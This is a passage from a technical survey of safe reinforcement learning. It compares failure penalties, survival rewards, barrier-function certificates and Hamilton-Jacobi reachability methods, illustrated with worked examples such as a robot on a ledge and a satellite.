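A safe policy never incurs the penalty p, so its return is the same for every p, and changing p can't change the ranking of the safe policies. The penalty only has to be large enough that every unsafe policy has a lower return than the best safe one.

A large enough penalty p makes leaving the viability kernel the worse choice from every state in it, even though discounting shrinks penalties that come late. If the robot stands on the ledge for 100 steps before jumping, the penalty counts for less than a thirty-thousandth of its size at the start. The proof compares any unsafe policy with a second one that copies it until it is about to leave the kernel and then acts safely. Both earn the same up to that point, and the discount accumulated by then applies equally to everything that follows, so it cancels and the time of departure doesn't matter. The agent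 can gain only a bounded amount by leaving, because rewards are bounded. It also incurs the penalty within T_f steps of leaving, so the penalty keeps at least a fraction γ^T_f of its size, and a large enough p outweighs any gain. On the ledge, waiting k steps and then jumping changes the robot's total by 0.9ᵏ(2 − p), which is negative for every k once p is above 2.

The same comparison gives a formula for the threshold in discrete time:

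p* = [R_U(1 − γ^(T_f + 1))/(1 − γ) + (R_out − R_in)/γ − V_min] / γ^T_f

R_U is the largest reward available in an unviable or failed state, R_out is the largest reward for any step that ends outside the kernel, and R_in is the smallest reward for a step that ends inside it. V_min is the lowest value that any state in the kernel has under the best safe policy. Any p above this p* is sufficient, but a smaller one may also work. For the ledge robot, T_f = 0, R_U = 0, R_out = 12, R_in = 0.2 and V_min = 8.75, so p* is about 4.4. The formula applies the penalty one step after the jump, so this is equivalent to a penalty of 3.9 at the jump, about twice what the robot needs.

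Two other groups derived penalties that require less knowledge. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, give the agent a reward of −C on every step after a failure, forever. They proved that every safe action beats every unsafe one if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max,

where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest task rewards and H is the most steps that can pass between an unsafe action and the failure. The proof compares the best conceivable doomed run, which earns r_max until it fails, with the worst conceivable safe run, which earns r_min forever.

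*Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) uses a penalty of r_max/(γⁿ(1 − γ)), which depends only on the discount factor γ, the largest reward r_max and the number of states n, provided that no task reward is negative. The number of states can replace T_f because a doomed run in a deterministic problem can never return to an earlier state. If it could, the agent could repeat the loop forever and would not be doomed. The penalty also makes it possible to test whether a safe policy exists. Safe runs total at least zero and unsafe runs total less than zero, so the optimal value is negative exactly when there is no safe policy.

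| Penalty rule | What the designer has to know | Size for the ledge robot, charged at the jump |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact threshold | The whole problem | 2 |
| Massiani and colleagues | Rewards in and out of the kernel, T_f, lowest safe value | 3.9 |
| Thomas and colleagues | Range of rewards, H | 10 |
| Miller and colleagues | Largest reward, number of states | 165 |

(The last row assumes that the episode ends after one step in the failure state.)

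### Slow failures and misplaced rewards

The factor 1/γ^T_f can make p* very large. Massiani and colleagues illustrate this in continuous time with a robot on a shelf of length L. Rewards at time t are discounted by a factor of e^(−t/τ), so an agent with a small τ gives little weight to later rewards. The robot moves at speed v and gets −1 per unit of time on the shelf, except at the far end, where it gets 0. If it drives off the near edge, it gets +1 per unit of time while it falls, then breaks on the ground after a time T_f.

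At the near edge, the robot can either drive to the far end at a cost or fall and enjoy the trip. The smallest penalty that makes driving the better choice is

p* = τ(2 − e^(−L/(vτ)))e^(T_f/τ) − τ.

With τ = 1, L = 1 and v = 0.2, the threshold is about 4.4 when the fall takes 1 unit of time and 39 when it takes 3. Nearly all of the increase comes from the delay before the penalty. If the designer applied the penalty when the robot left the shelf instead of when it hit the ground, the thresholds would be about 1.6 and 1.9. Massiani and colleagues accordingly advise penalising the earlier of two unviable states when one leads to the other.

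Making the agent more far-sighted also reduces the effect of delay, but only up to a point. For T_f = 1, the threshold falls from about 59 at τ = 0.2 to about 4.2 at τ = 1.5. It then rises slowly towards 6, because a far-sighted robot gives more weight to the whole unpleasant drive along the shelf.

The penalty also has to offset task rewards that are in the wrong places. Massiani and colleagues show this with a simulated satellite, whose state is its distance from a planet and its speed towards or away from the planet. A small thruster pushes it in or out. Its task is to hover at a distance of 10, and it crashes at 1 and loses radio contact at 15. They computed the value function for three ways of describing the task, using a grid of 401 by 301 states and γ = 0.6.

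| Task reward | Penalty needed |
| --- | --- |
| 1 at distance 10 with zero speed, 0 elsewhere | Anything above 0 |
| 1 at any distance from 9 to 11, whatever the speed | 111 |
| −1 at any speed of 2 or more, minus the square of the thrust | 136 |

Although all three rewards sound like reasonable descriptions of hovering, the one in the second row still rewards a satellite moving too fast to stop as it passes through the band, which makes some doomed states attractive. In the third row, a fast satellite that could still be saved gets a negative reward for every step it spends slowing down, and crashing ends those negative rewards. The thresholds are about a hundred times the rewards partly because the discounting is steep. At γ = 0.6, a penalty of 111 that is ten steps away counts for only 0.67.

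Positive rewards inside the kernel and negative ones outside it never raise p*. This rule is useful to a designer who knows even roughly where the kernel lies. The jump reward of 12 breaks the rule, since the robot earns it by leaving the kernel.

With a large enough penalty, every state inside the kernel has a higher value than every state outside it, so the value function also shows which states are in the kernel. On the ledge, any cutoff between 0 and 8.75 separates the safe places from the failure state. In continuous time, and under some smoothness conditions, the value function minus such a cutoff is a barrier function. But the cutoff can be hard to find. For the satellite with the speed charge, it has to lie between −4.54 and −4.53. A designer who guessed 0 would get only part of the kernel, and the satellite might be unable to stay inside that part.

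### When the designer accepts some risk

All of this requires the permitted risk to be exactly zero. Many designers instead allow a limited amount of risk, as in constrained Markov decision processes, where the agent maximises its return while keeping an expected cost below a limit. Some language model training also uses average-cost constraints. Massiani and colleagues use a two-state example to show that a penalty can't reliably enforce such a limit.

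An agent starts in a safe state, where it can stay for a reward of 0 or leave for a reward of 1 and then fail. The designer limits the discounted risk, which is the expected value of γᵗ where t is the time of failure, to η = 0.01. With γ = 0.1, an agent that leaves with probability θ has a discounted risk of 0.1θ and a return of 0.1θ, so the best permitted policy leaves with probability 0.1. A penalty p changes the return to

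0.1θ(1 − 0.1p).

If p is below 10, the optimal agent always leaves, and if p is above 10, it never does. At p = 10 the bracket is zero and every θ is optimal, including the θ = 1 of an agent that always fails. No penalty singles out 0.1. (This calculation covers a single choice. If the agent chooses afresh at every step, the permitted probability is 1/11, but the tie at p = 10 remains.)

This happens because the best policy under a risk budget is generally a random mixture of safe and unsafe actions, whereas an ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise. A penalty can make a mixture optimal only by making the actions in it equally good, and then every other mixture of them is optimal too. Duality theory guarantees that some penalty makes the right policy one of the optimal ones, as a penalty of 10 does here, but a learning algorithm may return any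 of the others.

Discounting also weakens the limit. An agent that waits one step and then leaves for certain has a discounted risk of 0.1² = 0.01, which is within the budget. At γ = 0.9, the ledge robot could plan to enter the failure state at step 44 and still satisfy a limit of 0.01. A limit of zero prevents this, because no finite delay reduces the discounted risk to zero.

One way to keep using penalties is to include the budget in the state. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) do this with Sauté Markov decision processes, which add the safety constraint to the state and reshape the objective so that the constraint holds with probability one. Jiang, Mai and colleagues likewise add the accumulated cost to the state and penalise only the runs that break the constraint. The current state then shows whether the budget has been exceeded, so a reward can penalise this like any other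 failure.

### A slippery ledge

The theorem also assumes that actions have definite results. Suppose instead that the ledge is wet, and on every step that starts there the robot slips into the failure state with probability 0.01, whether it tries to stay or to walk away. If it keeps trying to stay, the value W of being on the ledge satisfies

W = 1 − 0.01p + 0.99 × 0.9 × W, so W = (1 − 0.01p)/0.109.

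Standing in the middle forever is worth 5, and accepting the risk is worth the same when p = 45.5. The robot accepts the risk when p is lower and withdraws to the middle when p is higher.

| Penalty p | Dry ledge | Wet ledge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Jumps | Jumps |
| 2.5 | Stays on the ledge | Jumps |
| 10 | Stays on the ledge | Stays on the ledge until it slips |
| 50 | Stays on the ledge | Withdraws to the middle |

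An engineer who tested a penalty of 10 on the dry ledge would have found the best safe policy, but on the wet ledge the same penalty produces a robot that falls after 100 steps on average.

The robot can no longer remain safe on the wet ledge, so the safe region shrinks to the wall and the middle. Massiani and colleagues expect their result to extend to noisy systems if the viability kernel is replaced with the invariance kernel, the states from which some policy avoids failure regardless of the noise. The extension holds on the wet ledge, but the penalty threshold now depends on the slip probability q. It is 0.5/q − 4.5, which comes to 495.5 at q = 0.001. Rarer slips require a larger penalty to make the robot avoid the risk, and no single penalty is large enough for every q.

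The noisy version of Miller and colleagues' rule has the same dependence because it divides their penalty by the smallest probability of any n-step path. For the wet ledge, the resulting penalty is about 17,000. A designer who knows only the smallest probability of a single transition has to divide by that probability raised to the power n, which increases the penalty to about 16 billion.

If every state carries some risk, no policy is safe, and the penalty determines how much task reward the robot gives up to reduce risk. Suppose the robot also fails with probability 0.001 per step in the middle and 0.0001 at the wall. When p exceeds about 332, it leaves the middle for the wall, giving up more than half of its task reward per step to cut its risk to a tenth. A larger penalty is no longer harmless, so the designer has to decide how bad a failure is relative to lost task reward. Massiani and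 colleagues expect penalties to make policies worse in such problems. They suggest constraints that bound the risk instead, but these bring back the difficulties of the previous section.

An agent with a safety filter can do as well as the best safe policy without any penalty for failure. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues) proves this for an agent that is trained and then run with the filter, in noisy problems where the probability of failure has to be exactly zero. The filter changes an action only if a possible result lies outside the largest region that the agent can keep safe. On the wet ledge, the filter would stop the robot from stepping out of the middle, whatever the probability of slipping, and the robot would earn 5.

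The filter has another advantage when learning is imperfect. A policy within ε of the best return in the filtered problem is safe and within ε of the best safe return. The theorem on penalties covers only policies that are exactly optimal. On the dry ledge with p = 3, a robot that jumps with probability 0.001 at each step has a value of 9.99, against 10 for one that never jumps, and it is certain to fail eventually. With p = 1000, the same robot has a value of about 0.1, and a robot that loses only 0.01 jumps about once in a million steps. A larger penalty therefore makes near-optimal policies safer, but no penalty makes all of them safe. The filter requires computing the safe region first, whereas a penalty requires only a way to detect failure.

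Some algorithms also add their own randomness. The widely used soft actor-critic adds a bonus equal to the entropy of the agent's choices, a measure of their randomness, times a number called the temperature. Its optimal policy gives every action some probability, so no finite penalty makes it completely safe. At a temperature of 1 and a penalty of 12, the ledge robot is still up to 1/22,000 as likely to jump as to stay. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) proved in *Viability of Future Actions* that a large enough penalty brings this policy as close as desired to the best policy under strict safety constraints with the same entropy bonus. Above a finite penalty threshold, the two policies have the same most likely actions, so a designer can train with the bonus and then run only those actions.

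The entropy bonus may also keep an agent away from risky places such as wet ledges. An agent that has to avoid unsafe actions can't act very randomly where few actions are safe, so it earns less of the bonus there and tends to stay away. In a grid world with a cliff, Massiani and colleagues found that raising the temperature moved the agent's preferred path away from the edge and made it slower to reach its target. In their tests, such policies withstood stronger action noise than was present in training, but they leave a proof of this robustness to future work.

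### The Minmax penalty

*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2024) defines the Minmax penalty as the smallest penalty for unsafe states that leads to safe optimal policies regardless of the task rewards. Its agents try to reach safe goal states while minimising the probability of ending in unsafe ones, so a "safe" policy is one that is as unlikely to fail as the environment allows. This definition still makes sense when some risk is unavoidable.

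Two properties of the environment bound the penalty. The diameter D is the longest expected time that a policy can take to reach an end state, among policies that are sure to reach one. The controllability C is the smallest non-zero difference between two deterministic policies in their probability of failing. An agent that chooses a riskier policy increases its probability of failing by at least C, and over the whole episode it can gain at most (R_max − R_min)D in task reward. A penalty larger than

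(R_max − R_min)D/C

therefore makes the extra risk a bad bargain. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, episodes last up to 100 steps and the smallest difference in risk is 0.01, this comes to 10,000. As on the wet ledge, small differences in risk require large penalties. The formula gives no finite answer for the ledge robot itself, which can take arbitrarily long to end its episode.

This value is not always the exact threshold, although an early version of the theorem stated that it was, and that any smaller penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe for all task rewards. Suppose an agent makes one choice, between a safe goal and an unsafe one, with task rewards between 0 and 1. Then D = 1 and C = 1, so the formula gives a penalty of 1, which means a reward of −1 at the unsafe goal. But if the task gives 1 for the safe goal, the agent goes there even when the unsafe goal gives −0.5 or 0. Even the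 weaker claim, that the policy is unsafe for some task rewards, fails here, because the safe goal always gives at least 0 and so any negative reward at the unsafe goal is enough.

The 2024 version corrected the statement to say only that the Minmax penalty lies between a lower and an upper bound. It also added that estimating the penalty accurately is NP-hard, so no efficient method probably exists for all environments. The part of the statement that matters for safety still holds, since a penalty beyond the cautious bound is sufficient.

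Nangue Tasse and colleagues use a chain-walk, a simple environment in which an agent moves along a row of states, to show why the size of the penalty matters. They learned optimal policies for a range of penalties and measured how often each policy failed and how long learning took. A penalty that was too small could produce unsafe behaviour, while one that was too large could slow learning.

The practical algorithm estimates a penalty from the agent's learned values and replaces the reward for an unsafe transition with that penalty, which is stronger than subtracting the penalty from the reward. Replacing the ledge robot's reward of 12 with any reward below 10 would stop the jump. In a grid world with lava, the agent learned a short or a long route to its goal depending on how often its moves slipped. In Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, it failed much less often than agents trained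 with constrained methods whose cost limit was set to zero. Its returns were lower, partly because the task rewarded any movement towards the goal, including through hazards.

A successor paper, *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), estimates the penalty more simply. The agent tracks the highest and lowest state values it has estimated so far and uses the difference as the penalty. The method works with any reinforcement learning algorithm and adds no settings to tune. In the paper's experiments, agents learned safe policies on high-dimensional control tasks.

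### What a very large penalty costs

Larger penalties can harm the agent that training produces, even though they do no harm to the optimal policy. Massiani and colleagues warn that very large penalties can cause poor exploration and numerical problems, and recommend the smallest penalty that is large enough.

The numerical trouble comes from using one function to represent both the penalty and the task. Suppose a neural network estimates the ledge robot's values with p = 10,000 and is wrong by 0.1% of the penalty, or 10. That error is larger than the difference in value between standing on the ledge forever and standing at the wall forever. The estimates may be accurate enough for the robot to avoid the jump but not to choose where to stand. Penalties that depend on the number of states can also be too large to store. With 1,000 states, γ = 0.9 and a largest reward of 1, the formula from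 Miller and colleagues gives about 6 × 10⁴⁶, beyond the range of the 32-bit numbers common in machine learning.

Miller and colleagues avoided penalties that large in their experiments by using the number of steps in an episode instead of the number of states. With γ = 0.995, 400 steps and a largest reward of 1, the penalty is about 1,500. They trained agents to switch between an untrusted controller and a backup in simulated driving and flying tasks. The agents stayed safe in every reported test, including from starting conditions outside the training set. But the researchers had tested the agents after each round of training and kept the best performer among the safe ones, which partly explains this result. In two of the tasks, a competing method used the untrusted controller more, so the trained agents there were safe but were not the best safe policies.

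Exploration gives a large penalty another drawback. During training, the agent tries random actions, and some algorithms include the results of those actions when estimating the value of each state. Suppose these random actions make the ledge robot jump on 1 in 30 of its steps on the ledge. With such an algorithm, any penalty above 21.5 gives the middle a higher estimated value than the ledge, even though the floor is dry and the trained robot would never need to jump. With p = 3 the robot would learn to stand on the ledge, and with p = 1000 it would learn to stay in the middle. In a well-known cliff-walking example, SARSA, which estimates values this way, learns a path away from the edge, while Q-learning, which calculates values as if the agent took the best action at every later step, learns the shorter path along it.

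Cautious predictions can have the same effect. Thomas and colleagues proved that their penalty remains effective with a learned model of the dynamics if the agent plans for the worst outcome possible under the model. In practice, planning for the worst was too conservative and harmed exploration, so they trained on the average prediction, which the proof doesn't cover. Their agents still broke the safety rules less often than the alternatives on several simulated walking and running tasks.

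Neural networks raise a more basic problem for the theory. The proof of p* relies on the values inside the viability kernel being independent of those outside it, so that the penalty can lower the values outside without changing those inside. A network that learns a very low value for one state also tends to lower its estimates for similar states, some of which may be safe. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees the best safe policy in that case.

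## Rewards that ask only for safety

A failure penalty has to outweigh any task reward the agent could gain by failing, so its size depends on the task. A designer can avoid this by leaving the task out of the reward. Tan and colleagues give an agent a reward of 1 for each step that ends outside the failure set and 0 for a step that ends inside it, which also ends the episode. An agent can't learn a task from this survival reward, but the value function it learns can serve as a certificate.

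### A threshold on the value function

An agent that can stay safe forever collects 1 at every step, so every state in the viability kernel has an optimal value of 1/(1 − γ). In an unviable state, the agent collects 1 only until it fails. If failure always comes within H steps, the state's value is at most (1 − γ^H)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and H = 10, viable states have a value of 100 and unviable states have a value of at most 9.6.

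Tan and colleagues' first theorem uses this gap. If V is the optimal value function and R is a threshold above (1 − γ^H)/(1 − γ) and no higher than 1/(1 − γ), then h = V − R is a barrier function. Failure states have values below the threshold, so h meets the first condition. The certified region, where V is at or above the threshold, is the whole kernel. From any state in the kernel, some action leads to another, where V is the same, so h doesn't have to fall at all. This is more than the second condition requires.

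In the ledge example, the wall, the middle and the ledge are all worth 10, and failure is worth 0. With R = 5, h is 5 in all three safe places and −5 at failure. The barrier function from the first section (2, 1 and 0) blocked the walk to the ledge at α = 0.5. This one allows the walk at every rate because it has the same value in all three safe places. But standing at the wall, standing on the ledge and pacing between them all earn 10, so the survival reward preserves the safe region without giving the robot any reason to do the task.

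The second theorem covers a learned value function that is wrong by up to ε. The threshold still separates the two groups of states if

ε < γ^H / (2(1 − γ)),

which is half the width of the gap. For γ = 0.99 and H = 10, this allows an error of about 45 on a scale from 0 to 100. (The paper prints 47, but an error of 47 could lift an unviable state to 56.6 and lower a safe one to 53, and no threshold would then separate them.) The tolerance depends heavily on H. If failures can take 500 steps to arrive, the permitted error is only 0.33. Slow failures shrink this gap by the same factor that made the failure penalty grow.

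Both theorems assume that each action has one definite result. With noise, the survival reward has an advantage over a failure penalty, because only an agent that never fails can earn 1/(1 − γ). Wherever perfect safety is possible, every optimal policy is therefore perfectly safe, however rare the accidents are. If the robot slips on the wet ledge with probability 0.01 per step, it stays in the middle or at the wall. But the gap in value nearly closes, with the ledge worth 9.9 and the middle worth 10, because the robot can usually walk off the ledge before it slips.

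### Return does not reveal a bad certificate

A safety filter can use the learned values without a model of the dynamics, because the value of an action, Q(s, a), includes the result of the next step. The filter allows an action if Q(s, a) is at least R and otherwise replaces it with the action that has the highest Q. On the dry ledge, jumping has a Q of 0 and every other action has a Q of 10, so the filter blocks only the jump.

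Tan and colleagues tested the idea on CartPole, a standard simulated problem in which a cart has to balance a pole. The system fails if the pole tilts by 12 degrees or the cart moves 2.4 units from the centre. They trained value networks of several designs, five times each, with R set to 50. They then sampled states and measured validity, the share of states in which both barrier conditions hold (with α = 0.1), and coverage, the share that the function declares safe. They also used each certificate to filter a policy that acts at random.

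| Value network | Return of trained agent (maximum 500) | Prediction error | Validity | Coverage | Steps survived by filtered random policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 493 | 2.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 9 |
| Output limited to 0–100 | 500 | 2.09 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 21 |
| Plain, also trained on failure states | 465 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 21 |

The plain network's agent balanced the pole almost perfectly, but its value function broke a barrier condition in half the sampled states and kept the pole upright for only nine steps under a random policy. Low prediction error does not reliably indicate validity either. Prediction error here is the temporal-difference error, the mismatch between V(s) and r + γV(s') that training is meant to reduce. The network with the lowest error in the table had lower validity than the network with limited output.

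A skilled agent keeps the pole near upright, so its return hardly depends on the values of states it never visits, but a certificate needs those values to be right. Episodes also stop at the edge of the failure set, so the network gets almost no training data from inside it. Tan and colleagues corrected this by sampling failure states and training the network to give them a value of 0. With both changes, a network reached a validity of about 100%, and starting episodes from more varied states increased coverage.

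Even with the best certificate, some random policies failed. Validity measured on samples is statistical evidence, and a proof is impossible when the system's dynamics are a black box. The agent also has to fail many times to learn where failure occurs. Tan and colleagues went on to test survival critics on simulated walking robots, where formally checking the barrier conditions remains an open problem.

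### Survival bonuses and stalling

Many designers add survival to the task instead of training it separately, by paying a bonus b for every step that doesn't end in failure. On the ledge, staying for ever is then worth 10 + 10b, and jumping is still worth 12, so any b above 0.2 stops the jump. (If the robot also collected b for the jump itself, as it did when an earlier example added a constant to every reward, b would have to exceed 0.22.)

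If failure is the only way a problem can end, this bonus works like a failure penalty of b/(1 − γ). Every policy that never fails gains b/(1 − γ), and a policy that fails loses the part of that sum it would have collected after failing. A bonus of 0.2 therefore corresponds to the exact threshold of 2 from the previous section, and it preserves the best safe policy for the same reason.

The equivalence no longer holds when the task can also end in success. Suppose an agent gets a prize of 10 for finishing, after which the episode stops, and γ = 0.9. Finishing now is worth 10 + b, and waiting forever is worth 10b, so the agent never finishes if b is above about 1.11. The distance to the goal makes no difference, because the agent loses the same stream of future bonuses whenever it arrives. In general, the agent stalls when b exceeds the prize times (1 − γ)/γ. At γ = 0.99 that threshold is about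 0.1, so making the agent more far-sighted can turn a harmless bonus into one that keeps it from ever finishing.

Sometimes no bonus works. Add an unsafe way to end the same task that pays 30 and counts as failure:

| Survival bonus b | Unsafe exit | Safe finish | Waiting for ever |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 30 | 12 | 20 |
| 4 | 30 | 14 | 40 |

The agent takes the unsafe exit when b is below 3 and waits forever when b is above 3. The safe finish is never optimal. A failure penalty above 20 would make it optimal, since a penalty doesn't reward the agent for delay. The designer could also keep the bonus and give a reward of b/(1 − γ) on success, as though the agent kept surviving after the episode ended. The bonus would then be equivalent to a penalty again.

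### Scoring a run by its worst moment

All the rewards so far add up over time, and a sum lets good steps compensate for a bad one. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, scores a run by its worst moment instead. It needs a safety margin g, a function of the state that is negative exactly on the failure set, such as the distance to a wall. The value of a state is the largest worst-case margin that any policy can achieve:

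V(s) = the maximum, over policies, of the minimum, over time, of g(sₜ).

The viability kernel is the set of states where V is at least zero. For the braking car, if g is the distance to the wall and the calculation lets the car pass through the wall, V is g minus the stopping distance. The first section used this same barrier function, chosen by hand, but computing the worst-moment value gives it from the distance alone.

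When each action has one result, the value satisfies

V(s) = min{g(s), the maximum, over actions, of V(s')}.

Other functions also satisfy it. With g equal to 2, 1, 0 and −1 in the four states of the ledge example, the true solution is V = g, but a function that is −5 everywhere also fits. A learner that reached this solution would classify every state as unsafe, and no further experience would correct it. Ordinary discounted values don't have this problem because their update is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two estimates closer together by at least a fixed factor. Repeated updates therefore converge to a single answer.

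Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, obtained a contraction by adding a discount factor. An earlier version of the idea came from Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues, in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*. The 2019 equation is

V(s) = (1 − γ)g(s) + γ min{g(s), the maximum, over actions, of V(s')}.

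One can read the equation as a game that stops after each step with probability 1 − γ and is then scored by the present margin. The equation has one solution, so Q-learning and similar algorithms can find it. But the solution mixes the present margin with the future value, and the present margin can be large even in an unviable state. Suppose the margin is 5 until failure k steps later and −1 from then on. The discounted value is then 5 − 6γᵏ. At γ = 0.9, a state one step from failure has a value of −0.4, which is correctly negative, but a state two steps away has a value of 0.14 and counts as safe. At γ = 0.99, states 19 or more steps from failure wrongly count as safe.

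When computed exactly, the discounted value is never below the true one, so its errors always enlarge the safe region. It converges to the true value only as γ approaches 1, so the survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls it a good approximation. However, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator* that the system can still leave an almost invariant set and fail. A stricter threshold can remove unviable states, but it also removes safe states with small margins.

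Their alternative drops both the discount and the contraction. It uses a function b(s, a), which is 1 if the state has already failed or if every later choice leads to failure, and 0 otherwise. The equation for b still has several solutions. One declares everything unsafe, and Castellano and colleagues prove that each of the others describes a region that the agent can keep safe for ever and can't enter from outside. On the ledge, the only solutions are the correct one and the one that declares everything unsafe, because the robot can walk between all three safe places. In a problem with two safe areas and no route between them, a solution might recognise only one area. Their algorithm avoids the solution that declares everything unsafe by starting from states that the designer already knows to be safe. It did better than the discounted method in a first test on a simulated pendulum, though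 the theory covers only deterministic systems with a finite set of actions.

Two papers from 2026 keep the contraction and recover the exact set. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* constructs an update with both properties. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* uses a running cost whose total is negative exactly for the states from which the system reaches the target set. This works because discounting doesn't change signs. If the cost is negative in the failure set and zero elsewhere, any run that fails has a negative total, however late the failure. But the total may be tiny. With γ = 0.9 and a cost of −1, a failure 100 steps away changes the total by less than 0.00003, and a neural network could easily fail to learn a difference that small.

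### Joining the worst moment to a task

Neither a worst-moment value nor the survival reward describes a task. One way to add a task is to score goals by their best moment. In a reach-avoid problem, the agent has to reach a goal without failing first, but failures after it arrives don't count. A robot whose goal is to reach a ledge therefore succeeds even if it then jumps off.

Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, study the stricter problem in which the agent must also stay safe after reaching its goal. They score a run by the smaller of its best goal reward and its worst safety margin, and prove that the best achievable score can be found by solving two simpler problems. The first is to find V_A(s), the best worst-case safety margin achievable from each state s, ignoring the goal. The second is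 a reach-avoid problem in which the goal reward r(s) is replaced by min{r(s), V_A(s)}, so the reward for reaching a goal can't exceed the safety margin the agent can maintain from there. In one of their tests, an agent learned to fly a simulated F-16 into a target airspace without crashing later.

The best policy for this score may need memory. If the only route to the goal passes a minor hazard, then from the same position the agent should take that route if it hasn't yet reached the goal and keep away if it has. Sharpless and colleagues therefore add to the state the best reward and the worst margin so far, and prove that no further history would help.

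A dense task reward, such as the ledge robot's pay for each step, needs something else. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, cap the task value with a safety value. Without the adversarial disturbances that they also allow, their equation for a deterministic problem is

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) min{r, g(s)} + γ min{r + the maximum, over actions, of Q(s', ·), S(s, a)}.

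Here S(s, a) is the discounted worst-moment value of taking action a and then following the agent's current policy. When the cap is high, the equation reduces to the ordinary task equation. However large the task reward is, the total can't exceed (1 − γ)g(s) + γS(s, a), so a sufficiently negative S keeps the total negative.

Suppose the ledge robot's margin is 20 in each safe place and −20 at failure. Jumping then has a safety value of −16 and a joint value of −13.2. Staying on the ledge is still worth 10, so the robot behaves like the best safe policy. Even a jump reward of 12,000 would raise the joint value of jumping only to −12.4.

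But the margin has to be on the right scale. With margins of 5 and −5, the cap lowers the returns of safe policies. Standing in the middle and walking to the ledge are then both worth 4.55, so the robot no longer has a reason to choose the place with the higher reward. Rao and colleagues scale the margin to the task's returns. A designer using their method no longer needs a penalty threshold, but does need to know roughly how high a safe policy's return can be.

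The two values depend on each other because S evaluates the policy that Q produces, and a small change in Q can switch that policy abruptly. Rao and colleagues deal with this by updating S on a faster timescale than Q. They prove that, for finite problems, the estimates converge to a set of optimal safety-constrained task values, and their neural-network versions had almost no safety violations on simulated control tasks. As before, the safe set is exact only as γ approaches 1.

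When outcomes are random, a designer may want a guaranteed minimum probability of success instead of a yes-or-no answer. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, define a reach-avoid probability certificate as any function that never exceeds the policy's true probability of reaching the goal without failing first. They compute one from a discounted equation that fixes the value at −M in the goal and M in the failure set. Wherever the solution V is negative, the probability of success is at least −V/M.

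This bound is safe to rely on but can be very weak. A run that succeeds after T steps contributes γᵀ, so at γ = 0.99 a policy that always succeeds after 300 steps gets a guarantee of only about 5%. Pan and colleagues divide by an estimate of the factor lost to discounting. The result is a more useful training signal, but it is an approximation, not a bound. They also warn that when the signal is too weak, an agent minimising its costs may learn to stay near its starting point.

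Discounting gives less weight to late events, so a discounted certificate for staying safe undercounts late failures and overstates safety. Discounting also makes a certificate for reaching a goal too conservative, because late successes are undercounted.

### Whether a discounted reward can mean "always"

The same problem appears when perfect safety is impossible. Suppose a robot stands on a platform from which it slips with probability 0.01 at each step. It can instead cross a bridge, which collapses with probability 0.2 but otherwise leads to ground where the robot is safe forever. A robot that stays is certain to slip eventually, so crossing gives the better chance of permanent safety, 0.8 against 0. But under the survival reward with γ = 0.9, staying is worth 9.08 and crossing is worth 8, so the robot stays.

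The robot crosses if the discount factor is above 0.960. If the slip probability q is only 0.001, however, the discount factor has to exceed 0.996 for the robot to cross, and if q is 0, the robot should stay. For any discount factor the designer chooses, a small enough nonzero slip probability makes the robot choose wrongly.

Alur and colleagues prove that for some sets of states and actions, no discounted reward works for all transition probabilities. Even if the reward can depend on the whole history, there are transition probabilities under which a policy that is optimal for the reward isn't optimal for the specification. They give the proof for reaching a goal and note that it adapts easily to safety. The proof relies on the fact that discounting makes the total reward after some step t negligible. The transition probabilities can be chosen so that a policy that eventually fails is very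 unlikely to fail within the first t steps, and its failure then barely changes the total reward.

Averages over an infinite run avoid this. If the reward is 1 until the first violation and 0 afterwards, the long-run average is 1 for a run that stays safe and 0 for a run that fails. Alur and colleagues show that the expected average then equals the probability of staying safe forever. On the platform, this probability is 0 for staying and 0.8 for crossing. Alur and colleagues left open whether average rewards could also express every formula of linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for properties of runs built from operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) gives a translation from LTL to average rewards, using rewards with a small memory of their own.

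A correct reward doesn't guarantee that an agent can learn from it. On the platform, staying is perfect if the slip probability is 0 but certain to fail eventually if it is one in a billion, and no practical number of trials can distinguish the two cases. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, identify exactly which formulas have this problem. An algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy with high probability, after a number of samples fixed in advance, if and only if a known finite number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run satisfies the formula. "The pole stays up for 500 steps" meets this condition, but "the pole always stays up" does not.

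The argument uses two environments that differ only in which of two actions is dangerous. In each, the agent starts in a state where one action leads to a good state with probability p and the other leads to a bad state with probability p. Otherwise, the agent stays where it is. Until it sees one of these rare transitions, it can only guess which action to avoid. The chance of seeing one in N tries is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is about 1% for p = 0.000001 and N = 10,000. For any N, a small enough p makes this chance as close to zero as desired.

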